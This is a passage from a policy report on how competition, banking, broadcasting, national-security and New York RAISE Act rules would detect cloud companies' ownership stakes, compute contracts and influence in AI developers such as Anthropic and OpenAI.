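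Section 6(b) also allows the FTC to demand annual reports. In the 1970s it used this power to collect yearly financial data from several hundred large manufacturers. Many of them challenged the orders in court, but an appeals court ruled for the FTC in 1978. Without a new law, the agency could in principle order a handful of cloud companies to report their stakes in AI developers every year. It would need clearance from the White House budget office only if it sent the same questions to ten or more companies.

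The FTC's reporting orders are probably the best argument that a new reporting rule is unnecessary. But the orders depend on a vote by the commissioners, and a later commission could end the program. The FTC must also keep trade secrets confidential, so an agency responsible for AI safety could not count on receiving the reports.

### The UK's material influence test

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can review a deal that gives one company material influence over another's policy. Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control. The next two are de facto control, which means being able to decide the policy in practice, and full legal control. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* explains that an investor's move up a level can allow the CMA to review the deal again.

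Under its guidance, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considers an investor with more than 25% of a company's votes likely to have material influence over it, and may examine holdings of 15% or more. Influence can also come from contracts or from an investor's expertise. Companies do not have to notify the CMA of their deals, so it has a team that looks for ones worth investigating.

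For the CMA to have jurisdiction, the target must also have enough UK sales, or the two companies together must have a large enough share of a UK market. Between 2024 and 2025 it applied these tests to four AI partnerships:

| Partnership | Date of decision | Did the cloud company have material influence? | Why the case closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | There was no merger to review |
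| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | UK sales and market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | There was no merger to review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control |

Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral, a French AI developer, and agreed to supply it with compute and distribute its models. The CMA found no material influence, but explained that a compute contract could create it if a developer came to depend on one supplier. The supplier might then be able to influence the developer's commercial policy even with a very small stake.

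The CMA repeated that point in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). By then, Amazon had invested $4 billion and had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Amazon consistently said it had no material influence over Anthropic. The CMA did not have to decide whether it did, because Anthropic's UK sales were no more than £70 million and the CMA found no UK market in which the two companies together had a 25% share.

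The published version of that decision blacks out some of Amazon's rights, but the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* reveals one. If anyone might take control of Anthropic, Amazon had to hear about it first so it could make a counteroffer. This right would not have let Amazon block a sale, but a rival bidder would have known that Amazon had a chance to outbid it.

Of the two cases about Anthropic, only Google's settled the question of influence. The CMA opened the public case page for its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) in July and decided in November that the partnership had not given Google material influence.

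### How Microsoft's influence escaped review

The OpenAI case was the longest and most revealing. In the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA investigated whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. It opened the case in December 2023 because it thought Microsoft might have played an important part in Sam Altman's return as chief executive the month before.

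The CMA considered Microsoft's investment and governance rights, its supply of compute, and its rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology. It concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute, such as the looser exclusivity terms Microsoft announced in January 2025, so it might have decided differently a few months earlier.

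By then the CMA could no longer review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, because it generally has four months to act after a deal closes or its main facts become public. In 2019 its staff had seen no reason to investigate, because the AI industry was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, it sent the CMA a briefing note. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably held material influence for years and the new agreements had not changed that.

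Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was therefore not important enough to review when it began, and the CMA's deadline for reviewing it had passed by the time OpenAI became important. A reporting rule with regular updates would not have extended that deadline, but it would have given the CMA a reason to look at the partnership as it grew.

The investigation also uncovered Microsoft's right, under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Microsoft never used the right, and the 2023 agreements left it out. If Microsoft had used the right and kept it, its nominee would have had a vote when that board dismissed Altman.

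### Judging each deal on its facts

Under the UK test, the CMA can find influence that voting rights alone would not show. It considered compute, licenses and informal contact between executives, and found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI even though Microsoft had no right to appoint a director at the time. The CMA could also compare the contracts with the companies' internal documents.

But the CMA's OpenAI decision took 15 months, and the partnership kept changing during the review. The CMA wrote that there was no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. A cloud company could not tell in advance, from a percentage alone, whether a new contract would give it either.

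The decisions also describe the partnerships only as they stood at the time. The CMA examined Google's ties to Anthropic before the two companies agreed to their current compute contract. It could open a new case if it thought Google had since gained material influence, but Google does not have to tell it about such changes, so the CMA would have to learn of them some other way.

Anthropic's small UK sales would probably not prevent a new UK review. The UK raised its sales threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but that is about 0.4% of Anthropic's worldwide revenue at its early 2026 rate.

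The European Union requires a greater degree of influence. Its merger law applies when an investor gains the possibility of "decisive influence" over a company, whether through shares, contracts or other means. The law sets no minimum shareholding, as Competition Policy International explains, but the influence must amount to control. In June 2024 the European Commission said it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission continued to examine the partnership's exclusivity terms under other competition rules.

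### Why the national-security committee sees only foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business, as well as much smaller investments in companies that work with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data. The federal regulation *31 CFR Part 800* calls these companies "TID U.S. businesses".

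For these companies, an investment of any size can fall under the rules if it gives the foreign investor one of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, a board observer or the right to nominate a director
- a part in important decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

These rules come close to what a reporting rule for AI stakes might need. They take account of access as well as ownership, since an investor with 1% of a company and a seat in the boardroom can learn more than one with 10% and no access. A right to see a developer's revenue would not be enough to bring an investment under the rules, because ordinary financial information does not count as technical information. Most filings are voluntary, but some investments in companies with export-controlled technology require a filing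 before closing.

Suppose Tarn buys 2% of Larch, which makes export-controlled technology, and gets a board observer. If Tarn is foreign, CFIUS can review the investment and may require changes to it. If Tarn is American, CFIUS has no jurisdiction, even if Tarn's stake is much larger.

CFIUS has no power to review investments in US developers by Amazon, Microsoft or Google's parent, Alphabet, because all three are incorporated and headquartered in the United States and no foreign person or government controls them. It could have power to review SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and the much smaller stake that an arm of TSMC bought in Anthropic, depending on what rights came with the shares. CFIUS keeps its filings confidential, so outsiders generally cannot tell whether it has examined such a deal.

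Some information about American deals reaches defense officials. According to the FTC, a law passed for the 2024 fiscal year requires some companies that file under HSR to send a copy to the Department of War as well. But the requirement applies only to companies already filing, so it does not extend to non-voting stakes.

| Regime | What triggers it | What the reviewer sees | Does the public see it? | Does it update after closing? |
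| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSR filing | Buying voting shares or assets above $133.9 million, with exemptions | The deal and documents about competition | No, apart from some notices that the wait ended early | Only if the buyer later passes a higher threshold |
| Clayton Act section 8 | A shared director or officer at two competitors | Nothing automatically, because there is no filing | Only what companies publish about their boards | No, but the ban continues to apply |
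| FTC order under section 6(b) | A vote by the commissioners | Whatever the order asks for, including contracts | Only what the FTC publishes | Only if the order asks for regular reports |
| UK merger review | Material influence or more, plus enough UK sales or market share | Contracts, internal documents and how the partnership works | A decision with some passages blacked out | No, but a higher level of control can allow a new review |
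| EU merger review | Decisive influence, plus enough sales | The deal and its effect on competition | A decision with some passages blacked out | No, but a new change of control can allow a new review |
| CFIUS review | Foreign control, or certain rights in a sensitive US business | The deal, the investor and its rights | Generally no | Usually only if CFIUS sets conditions |

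## How do banking and broadcasting rules measure influence without votes?

Two US agencies have tests that combine an investor's stake with its other ties to a company. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises many US banks, considers an investor's shares, contracts and business dealings when deciding whether the investor controls a bank. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, adds an investor's loans to its shares if the investor also supplies many of a station's programs. If these tests applied to AI developers, Amazon would probably count as controlling Anthropic under the Fed's test but not as an owner under the FCC's.

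### How the Fed defines control

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company. The Fed can then examine it, set capital requirements for it and keep it out of most other kinds of business. One aim of the law was to stop commercial companies from controlling banks.

An investor controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most directors. In 1970 Congress added a broader test, "controlling influence" over management or policies, because an investor could stay below those limits and still direct the bank. A federal appeals court later held that the broader test required only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank".

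Investors found it hard to predict how the Federal Reserve would apply such a broad test. *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) therefore set out the combinations of votes and other ties that lead the Fed to presume control. The investor can contest the presumption at a hearing. The table is based on the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). Any one of the listed ties is enough for the Fed to presume control, and an investor in a higher tier must also avoid the ties listed for lower tiers.

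| Share of any voting class | Ties through directors and managers | Ties through contracts and business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% or more | A quarter of the board; directors who can make or block major decisions; two people in senior management; or the chief executive | A right to restrict major decisions significantly; or business worth 10% of the company's annual revenue or expenses |
| 10% or more | More than a quarter of a board committee that can bind the company; or a rival slate that would bring the investor to a quarter of the board | Business worth 5% of revenue or expenses; or any business that is not on market terms |
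| 15% or more | The chair of the board; or one person in senior management | Business worth 2% of revenue or expenses |
| 25% or more | None needed | None needed |

The Fed also presumes that an investor controls a company if it holds a third or more of the company's total equity, including non-voting shares, regardless of how many votes it has. The same applies if the investor runs the company under a management contract or includes it in its consolidated accounts. The Fed presumes that an investor with less than 10% of every class of voting shares and none of these ties does not control the company.

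The Fed limited non-voting equity because it reasoned that managers listen to a large shareholder. Managers may need more money from the shareholder, and other investors would see a sale of its shares as a bad sign. A large shareholder also has a strong financial reason to seek influence. But the Fed accepted that non-voting shares give less influence than voting shares, so it set the limit at a third instead of a quarter.

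### Which contracts and dealings count

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* gives examples of contract rights that count as restricting a company's decisions. They include requirements to meet a financial target and vetoes over new lines of business, mergers, large investments and the hiring of senior managers. Rights to be consulted regularly or notified of important events generally do not count, and a board observer does not count as a director.

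Several rights that regulators found in AI partnerships, including Amazon's right to consult with Anthropic's managers, would therefore not count under this test. A ban on releasing a model elsewhere before it launches on the investor's cloud might count, because it restricts how the developer runs its business.

The limits on business dealings were more controversial. Some critics told the Fed that it was confusing influence over a contract with influence over the whole company. Others wanted the limits to cover only revenue, because they thought a large expense gave one company power over another only in unusual cases, such as when the relationship is hard to replace. One critic proposed letting an investor with 5% to 10% of a company's votes do business with it worth up to half the company's revenue or expenses.

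The Fed kept its limits but made one concession in the final rule, which counts only dealings that are large for the company receiving the investment. It had planned to also count dealings that were large only for the investor. The Fed reasoned that a contract that matters greatly to the investor may give the investor a motive to seek influence, but not the means to gain it.

Critics also warned that the limits would be too strict for start-ups. A young company with $5 million of annual revenue reaches the 10% limit with a single $500,000 contract. The Fed refused to make an exception for start-ups because it wanted to keep the rule simple.

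### When non-voting shares count as voting shares

The Fed treats an investor that holds a convertible security as already holding the shares that the security could become. Unlike Schedule 13D, the rule applies regardless of whether the investor can convert within 60 days. The Fed also declined to exempt conversion rights that depend on unlikely events, because it saw no practical way to measure an event's likelihood.

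Some non-voting shares gain votes only when their holder sells them. The Fed leaves these out of the holder's voting stake only if their terms limit how they can gain votes. They may do so in a sale:

- to the public, spread widely
- to the company itself
- in which no buyer, or group of associated buyers, gets 2% or more of a voting class
- to someone who already has more than half of every voting class

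The limits stop an investor from transferring a large block of votes to a buyer of its choice. If the shares would also gain votes in a sale that isn't on the list, the Fed counts them as voting shares from the start.

Anthropic's Class N shares, which generally gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, do not appear to have such limits. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions no restriction on the size of the sale, so Amazon could apparently sell its whole stake to one buyer.

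### Testing Amazon under the Fed's rule

Suppose the Fed's rule applied to Anthropic. If Amazon's 1,936 million Class N shares count as Class A, they join the 8,600 million or so existing Class A shares in the total:

1,936 ÷ (8,600 + 1,936) = 18.4%

That puts Amazon above 15%, where business worth 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue or expenses is enough for a presumption of control. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year over ten years. Those payments would be less than 2% of Anthropic's expenses only if its expenses exceeded $550 billion a year. Its largest known cost, compute and infrastructure, was about $9 billion in the first half of 2026.

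The payments may rise over time instead of staying at the average. The Fed would also normally use the previous year's accounts, which can be badly out of date for a company growing this fast. But Amazon would still exceed the 2% limit even if it received only a small fraction of the average.

Sales through Amazon could also take it past the limit. The three large cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Amazon accounted for a twentieth of those sales, its share would be 2.2% of Anthropic's revenue.

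Counting Amazon's remaining notes makes the result stronger. They would convert into another 1,548 million Class N shares:

(1,936 + 1,548) ÷ (8,600 + 1,936 + 1,548) = 28.8%

Amazon would then be above 25% and would control Anthropic by law, not just under a presumption it could contest. The notes' 12% cap might not prevent this, because Amazon can waive it. However, the Fed can leave shares out of the count in unusual cases.

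| What the test needs | Amazon's figure | Public or assumed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for directors now | None | Public |
| Share of Class A if its Class N shares count | 18.4% | Amazon's shares are public; the Class A total is an estimate |
| The same, with its remaining notes | 28.8% | Assumes the Fed ignores the cap |
| Business with Anthropic | About $11 billion a year | The ten-year minimum is public; the even spread is assumed |
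| Share of total equity | 14.6%, or 23.6% with its notes | Public |
| Right to restrict major decisions | Unknown | Some contract terms are blacked out |

How the Fed's rule would treat Amazon's stake in Anthropic depends mostly on how the Class N shares convert. If Anthropic had limited the sale of those shares in the way the Fed requires, Amazon would have no voting stake under the rule. The limits on contracts and business would not apply, and Amazon's share of total equity would be well below a third.

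Amazon would have a good argument if it only had to rebut a presumption of control. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, so Amazon could not outvote either. But in 2020 the Fed declined to write an exception for companies with a majority shareholder, partly because several companies can control the same bank under the Act. The Fed could still consider the founders' votes at a hearing.

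The result is therefore weak evidence that Amazon controls Anthropic in the ordinary sense. It mainly shows that Amazon can decide who gets a large block of votes and is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers, neither of which a 5% voting test would reveal.

### The loophole in the broadcasting rules

The FCC limits how many stations one company can own, so it must decide whose investments count as ownership. Before 1999 it generally counted a voting stake of 5% or more. This left a gap, because it usually ignored loans and non-voting shares that were, in the FCC's words, "of any size (even those over 50%)".

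A television network could therefore provide most of a station's money and many of its programs without the station counting toward the network's limit. The station's official owner would have had good reason to listen to the network, since the station could lose both its funding and those programs if the network withdrew its support.

In 1999 the FCC adopted the equity-debt-plus rule to close this gap. The "plus" is a tie to the station besides money. The rule, as the FCC later summarized it, counts an investor as an owner if both of these are true:

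- The investor supplies more than 15% of the station's weekly programming hours, or already owns a station, newspaper or cable system in the same market.
- The investor's shares and loans together exceed 33% of the station's total asset value.

The FCC's *Promoting Diversification of Ownership in the Broadcasting Services* (2010) defines total asset value as "the aggregate of all equity plus all debt" and counts voting and non-voting shares equally.

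Suppose a station has $40 million of equity and $60 million of debt. A network owns $10 million of its non-voting shares and has lent it $25 million, so the network's interest is $35 million of $100 million, or 35%. The network counts as an owner if it also supplies 20% of the station's programming, but not if it supplies 10% and owns nothing else in the market.

The FCC required both conditions because it wanted to count only interests "that are of concern" and avoid disrupting investment in broadcasting. A bank that lends half of a station's funding has no programs to promote and usually no competing station, so the rule doesn't count its loan.

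The FCC later relaxed the rule to help small businesses and new owners enter broadcasting. An investor could exceed 33% in a qualifying small company, generally as long as the investor's shares and loans together stayed below half of the company's total equity and debt. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's definition of these companies in 2011, and the agency brought it back in 2016.

The FCC has also used the 33% measure without the "plus" in broadcast license auctions, where it offers discounts to new entrants. To decide whether a bidder qualifies, the FCC counts anyone whose shares and loans exceed 33% of the bidder's value, even if they supply no programs. This makes it harder for an established company to get the discount by financing a newcomer.

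### Testing Amazon under the FCC's rule

To apply this rule to AI, a regulator would need a substitute for programming hours. The closest equivalent is probably compute, since a developer needs chips to operate just as a station needs programs to broadcast.

Amazon's share of Anthropic's compute is hard to measure. By the averages above, Anthropic pays Google, Amazon, Broadcom and SpaceX about $90 billion a year, of which Amazon's $11 billion is 12%. Without SpaceX, whose contracts either side can end early, Amazon's share is 21%. Adding Microsoft would lower both figures, but the first would still be below the 15% line and the second above it. Amazon's share could also change if the regulator counted chips or electricity instead of dollars.

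A full count would also require identifying every supplier. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, for example, but only Akamai's filings name both companies.

Amazon would meet this condition anyway if the regulator treated competing developers like stations in the same market, because it sells its own Nova models.

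At the $83 listing price, Amazon's shares were worth $161 billion and all of Anthropic's shares $1,097 billion. Amazon's remaining notes cost it roughly $5 billion, but would convert into shares worth $128 billion. Together, Amazon's shares and notes make up about 15% of the total if the notes are counted at cost, or 23.6% if they are counted at the value of those shares. Both figures are below 33%, and including Anthropic's other debts would lower them further.

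Book values could give the opposite result. A company's accounts leave out most of what investors will pay for its future growth, but they may show convertible notes at close to market value. Anthropic's own valuation in September implies that the remaining notes were worth about $109 billion. Suppose its books showed that amount and total assets of $300 billion, somewhat more than the roughly $238 billion of cash and investments it had after its listing. The notes alone would then be 36% of total assets.

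### What these tests would catch and miss

Both agencies' tests can cover private companies, so a version for AI could cover developers that haven't listed their shares. It could apply to Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, though the result would depend on what voting rights Microsoft's shares carry and how much OpenAI owes Microsoft.

The two rules would also cover different investors. A cloud company that held 35% of a developer's equity, all of it non-voting, and had no contracts with the developer would come under the Fed's rule but not the FCC's. A rival developer that held 10% of the company's shares and had made it a very large loan could come under the FCC's rule, but the Fed might find no control if the shares carried no votes and the loan had ordinary terms.

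Neither test would cover SpaceX, which charges Anthropic more each month than any other known supplier but has no known stake in it. The Fed's presumptions about business dealings apply only to investors with at least 5% of a voting class, and the FCC's rule requires a financial interest above 33%. Broadcom would probably fall outside both tests too. Even if it accepted all $42 billion of notes it has agreed to take, they would be only about 4% of Anthropic's value at the listing price.

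### Why these rules are not a ready-made reporting system

An investor that exceeds the Fed's or the FCC's limits faces consequences far more serious than having to file a report. If Anthropic were a bank, Amazon would have to reduce its ties or become a bank holding company, which would be very difficult while it ran its retail and cloud businesses. A broadcaster that exceeds the FCC's limits may have to sell another station. Investors therefore have strong reasons to keep their deals just below the limits.

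Errors also do more harm under such rules than under a reporting rule. Wrongly treating Amazon as controlling a bank could force it to sell shares, while wrongly requiring a report would mean some legal work and might expose some confidential information. A reporting rule could therefore use the Fed's method without requiring proof that everyone it covered had control.

The Fed wrote that its 2020 rule created no regular reporting requirements, but bank investors report under other rules. One of them, eCFR's *Transactions requiring prior notice*, requires 60 days' written notice to the Fed before anyone acquires control of a bank holding company or certain state banks. This rule covers purchases of voting shares, so it would not by itself reveal a large non-voting stake.

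Both agencies also work within licensing systems. Banks need charters and stations need licenses, so regulators know which companies their rules cover and can require them to provide information. No US agency licenses frontier AI developers. A regulator would first have to decide which companies count as developers, then obtain compute figures that many of them treat as trade secrets.

The closest existing form may be Standard Form 328, the *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, which US defense contractors must complete to get clearance to handle classified information. A contractor must disclose whether any foreign person owns 5% or more of any class of its equity, voting or non-voting. It must also disclose foreign directors, foreign powers to appoint managers, foreign contracts and debts, and any single foreign source that provides 5% or more of its revenue or net income. The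 contractor files the form and must report material changes later, so the government does not have to rely on investors to report themselves. If the same questions covered cloud companies instead of foreigners, Anthropic would have to disclose Amazon's shares, notes and compute contract on one form. It would also have to disclose its contract with SpaceX, because the question about contracts applies whether or not the other party owns shares.

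## Has any law or proposal set such a threshold for AI developers?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes closest. From January 1, 2027, it requires privately held frontier developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them. Publicly traded developers have to name only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the requirement takes effect, so it will not have to name Amazon or Google. No one appears to have proposed a Schedule 13D specifically for AI developers.

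### What New York requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Most of it concerns safety. For example, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The ownership rule is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

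Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from building, releasing or running a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's oversight costs. The statement gives the developer's names, offices and contacts, and lists its owners:

| | Privately held developer | Publicly traded developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current owners it must list | 5% or more | 50% or more |
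| Former owners it must list, going back five years | 5% or more | None |

Section 1428 requires the developer to provide only the owners' names. The developer does not have to disclose the size of each stake, the votes or board rights attached to it, the owner's purpose, its contracts with those owners, or where it gets its compute. A Schedule 13D covers most of this, but not the compute.

The duty falls on the developer, not its investors. Amazon and Microsoft also train models, and if they qualify as large frontier developers, they will have to file statements about their own owners. They will not have to report their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

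A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. If a private developer gained a new 5% owner, that would probably be a material change, but section 1428 sets no deadline in days for reporting it.

A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any oversight costs it owes. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $1,000 a second. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), counts failure to file a disclosure statement among these violations.

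The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but it is less clear whether the list will also name their owners. Excluding contact details would be unnecessary if the list gave only developers' names, so legislators may have expected it to include owners too.

Someone could also request a disclosure statement under New York's freedom of information law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts incident reports and risk assessments from such requests, but section 1428 contains no exemption for disclosure statements. A developer could still argue that its list of owners is a trade secret.

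### Which developers have to file

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other training that materially changes the model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a parent with it. If Tarn, the invented cloud company, controlled a start-up with $50 million of revenue, Tarn's revenue would count too, and the start-up would have to file once it trained a big enough model. Tarn's revenue would not count if it held a large stake without control.

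Anthropic easily passes the revenue test, but it is less clear whether it passes the compute test. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

Anthropic probably still has to file, because one model above the threshold is enough and Kaplan's statement covers only most of the 2026 models. A model also counts as soon as training starts if the developer intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic plans to start training its next large model in January, which could bring the company under the Act even if no earlier model had.

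Kaplan's statement raises more doubt about the threshold itself. As training methods improve, a developer could build one of the world's most capable models without passing 10^26 operations, and New York would learn nothing about its owners. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the same threshold but would require the regulator to review it on a fixed schedule, and would eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

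### Applying the rule on January 1, 2027

The table assumes that each company has trained a model above the compute threshold.

| Developer | Status | Owners it would probably list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Private | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, SoftBank and possibly Amazon |
| Anthropic | Public since November 19, 2026 | None, unless votes alone count |
| Google | Owned by Alphabet, which is public | Alphabet |
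| Meta | Public | None, unless votes alone count |

Whether Amazon is on OpenAI's list depends on how much of its promised $50 billion it has paid. At the valuation OpenAI announced in February 2026, Amazon would reach a 5% stake after paying about $42 billion. Money OpenAI has raised from others since then would increase that figure.

If Anthropic were still private, it would almost certainly have to list Amazon and Google. The Act refers to an "interest" in the developer without limiting it to voting shares, so Amazon's and Google's non-voting stock should count. Anthropic would also have to list former owners, such as the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which held about 8% of the company until it sold its shares in 2024.

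The 50% test may rest on an assumption that the SEC's rules already reveal the large owners of public companies. They do reveal large owners with voting shares, but Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they appear neither in New York's list nor in a Schedule 13D. The public knows about their stakes from Anthropic's prospectus, which will go out of date.

The same thing could happen with OpenAI if it lists its shares in 2027 and gives Microsoft non-voting stock. OpenAI would have named Microsoft in its January statement to New York, but could leave Microsoft out when it next renewed the statement, and Microsoft would not have to file with the SEC.

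The wording is unclear for a private developer with a public parent. The 5% test applies if the developer "or the ultimate parent" is privately held, and the 50% test applies if either is publicly traded. xAI is private, but its parent, SpaceX, is public, so on a literal reading both tests apply to xAI. It would then have to list anyone who owned 5% of it in the five years before filing, including investors from before SpaceX bought it. If only the parent's status matters, xAI can leave them out. Google's statement could raise the same problem if a subsidiary of Alphabet files it.

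### Do Anthropic's founders own a "fifty percent interest"?

Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single share that has no claim on profits. The Act requires the company to list them if this counts as a "fifty percent or greater interest" that they "beneficially own", but it defines neither phrase.

One reason to count voting power as ownership is that the SEC treats anyone with the power to vote a share as its beneficial owner, even if someone else gets the profits. A list of majority owners would also be of little use if it left out the people with most of the votes. The RAISE Act defines "person" to include a group acting in concert, so the seven founders could count as one owner.

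On the other hand, an interest in a company usually means a share of its value, and the founders own only about 12.6% of Anthropic. If power alone counted as an interest, the case for listing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors, would be at least as strong as the case for listing the founders.

The voting argument is somewhat stronger, because the legislature chose the word "beneficially", which has a settled meaning in securities law. A cautious company would list the founders anyway, since their control is already public. The answer matters more for other developers, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes but a much smaller share of the stock, and Alphabet, whose two founders together have long held about half of the votes.

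None of these readings would bring in Amazon or Google, which together own well under half of Anthropic.

### What New York could add without a new law

Under the Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, collects the statements. Section 1428 lets the office prescribe the form of the statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". Wiley notes that the office can adopt further reporting requirements to support safety and transparency.

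The office could therefore ask a public developer to name everyone with a 5% economic stake and to list its board observers, vetoes and largest compute contracts. A developer might argue in court that the legislature deliberately set the threshold for public companies at 50%. The office would have a better case for asking about contracts and board rights, because the legislature set no limit on those questions.

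No such rule has appeared. *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that Hochul was considering more safety measures in September but announced no specific rule. The office had just hired its first full-time employee, although other department staff were already working on the law.

The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Anthropic went public nine days after the portal opened. If it registered before then, its first statement could have included Amazon and Google, but it had no legal duty to file that early.

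### Could federal law override New York?

Congress can replace state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. Wiley said the RAISE Act was in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal AI law. In August 2026 ARI wrote that Congress was still weighing many proposals.

OpenAI published one of the most developed of these proposals in June. Khan (2026) reproduces and comments on the text in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the rules shared by California, New York and Illinois, and then stop states from making separate rules about "the same frontier safety risks".

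New York's list of owners would probably not survive the first step, because the state laws don't share it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California's frontier AI law has no similar requirement. Whether New York could keep the list as a separate rule would depend on whether it concerns a "frontier safety risk". Khan expects years of litigation over that phrase unless Congress defines it precisely.

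Khan also warns that preemption could void state laws before the federal system works. That gap could last years, because much of OpenAI's plan relies on tests and auditors that do not yet exist.

Under ARI's version of preemption, a developer could satisfy a state rule by following a federal one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. ARI proposes no federal rule on ownership, so developers would still have to file the list in New York.

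### Why the federal proposals leave out owners

The federal proposals deal mainly with what a developer's models can do and how the developer tests them. Khan lists risk evaluations, transparency reports, outside audits and a condition on government purchases as the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan. The audits would cover a developer's governance structures, so an auditor might learn that an investor holds a veto, but investors would not have to report anything.

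ARI proposes reports modeled on SEC reporting, but for a different purpose. Developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training would report confidentially on how far they had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change. A regulator would learn, for example, how much compute a developer had given to AI systems working on their own, but not who supplied that compute.

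Senator Mark Warner introduced two relevant bills in July. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes no ownership requirement in either. One bill would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release and create a public registry of these models. A developer that refused access could owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market.

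Warner's other bill would make large data centers report their use of electricity and water. It would also override contract clauses that kept these figures confidential. A similar provision would be useful in any law requiring companies to disclose compute contracts. The reports described in the summary would show how much power a data center used but not which developer rented it. King & Spalding thought Congress unlikely to pass the bills in their current form before its session ended.

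In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or had very large computing clusters. The executive order behind the proposal called for information about who owned and held each model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This information could have shown that a cloud company held a copy of its partner's model, which a list of shareholders would not show. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department adopted the rule.

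Most of these proposals would not let the government stop a release. Warner's bill requires access but not approval, and OpenAI's plan would let developers release a model even if the evaluators objected. This weakens a reasonable argument for leaving owners out. Under that argument, a regulator that can test a model or stop its release does not need to know whether an investor pressed for the release, because an unsafe model would fail either way. Tests also cannot show whether one cloud company has gained power over two competing developers.

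### A proposal to separate cloud revenue

The proposals that deal most directly with these investments would work through the SEC. In June 2026 Hera Hyeonseo Lee, a doctoral student in sociology, petitioned the agency to change its rules for companies that sell cloud computing. Anyone can submit such a petition, and the SEC does not have to act on it.

Lee's main request in *Petition for Rulemaking* (2026) is that cloud companies disclose what share of their cloud revenue comes from businesses in which they hold shares, debt or convertible notes. Lee argues that investors can't tell how much of a cloud company's growth comes from customers it has financed. For example, Anthropic spent $2.66 billion with Amazon's cloud business in the first nine months of 2025, and that money looks the same in Amazon's accounts as money from an unrelated customer.

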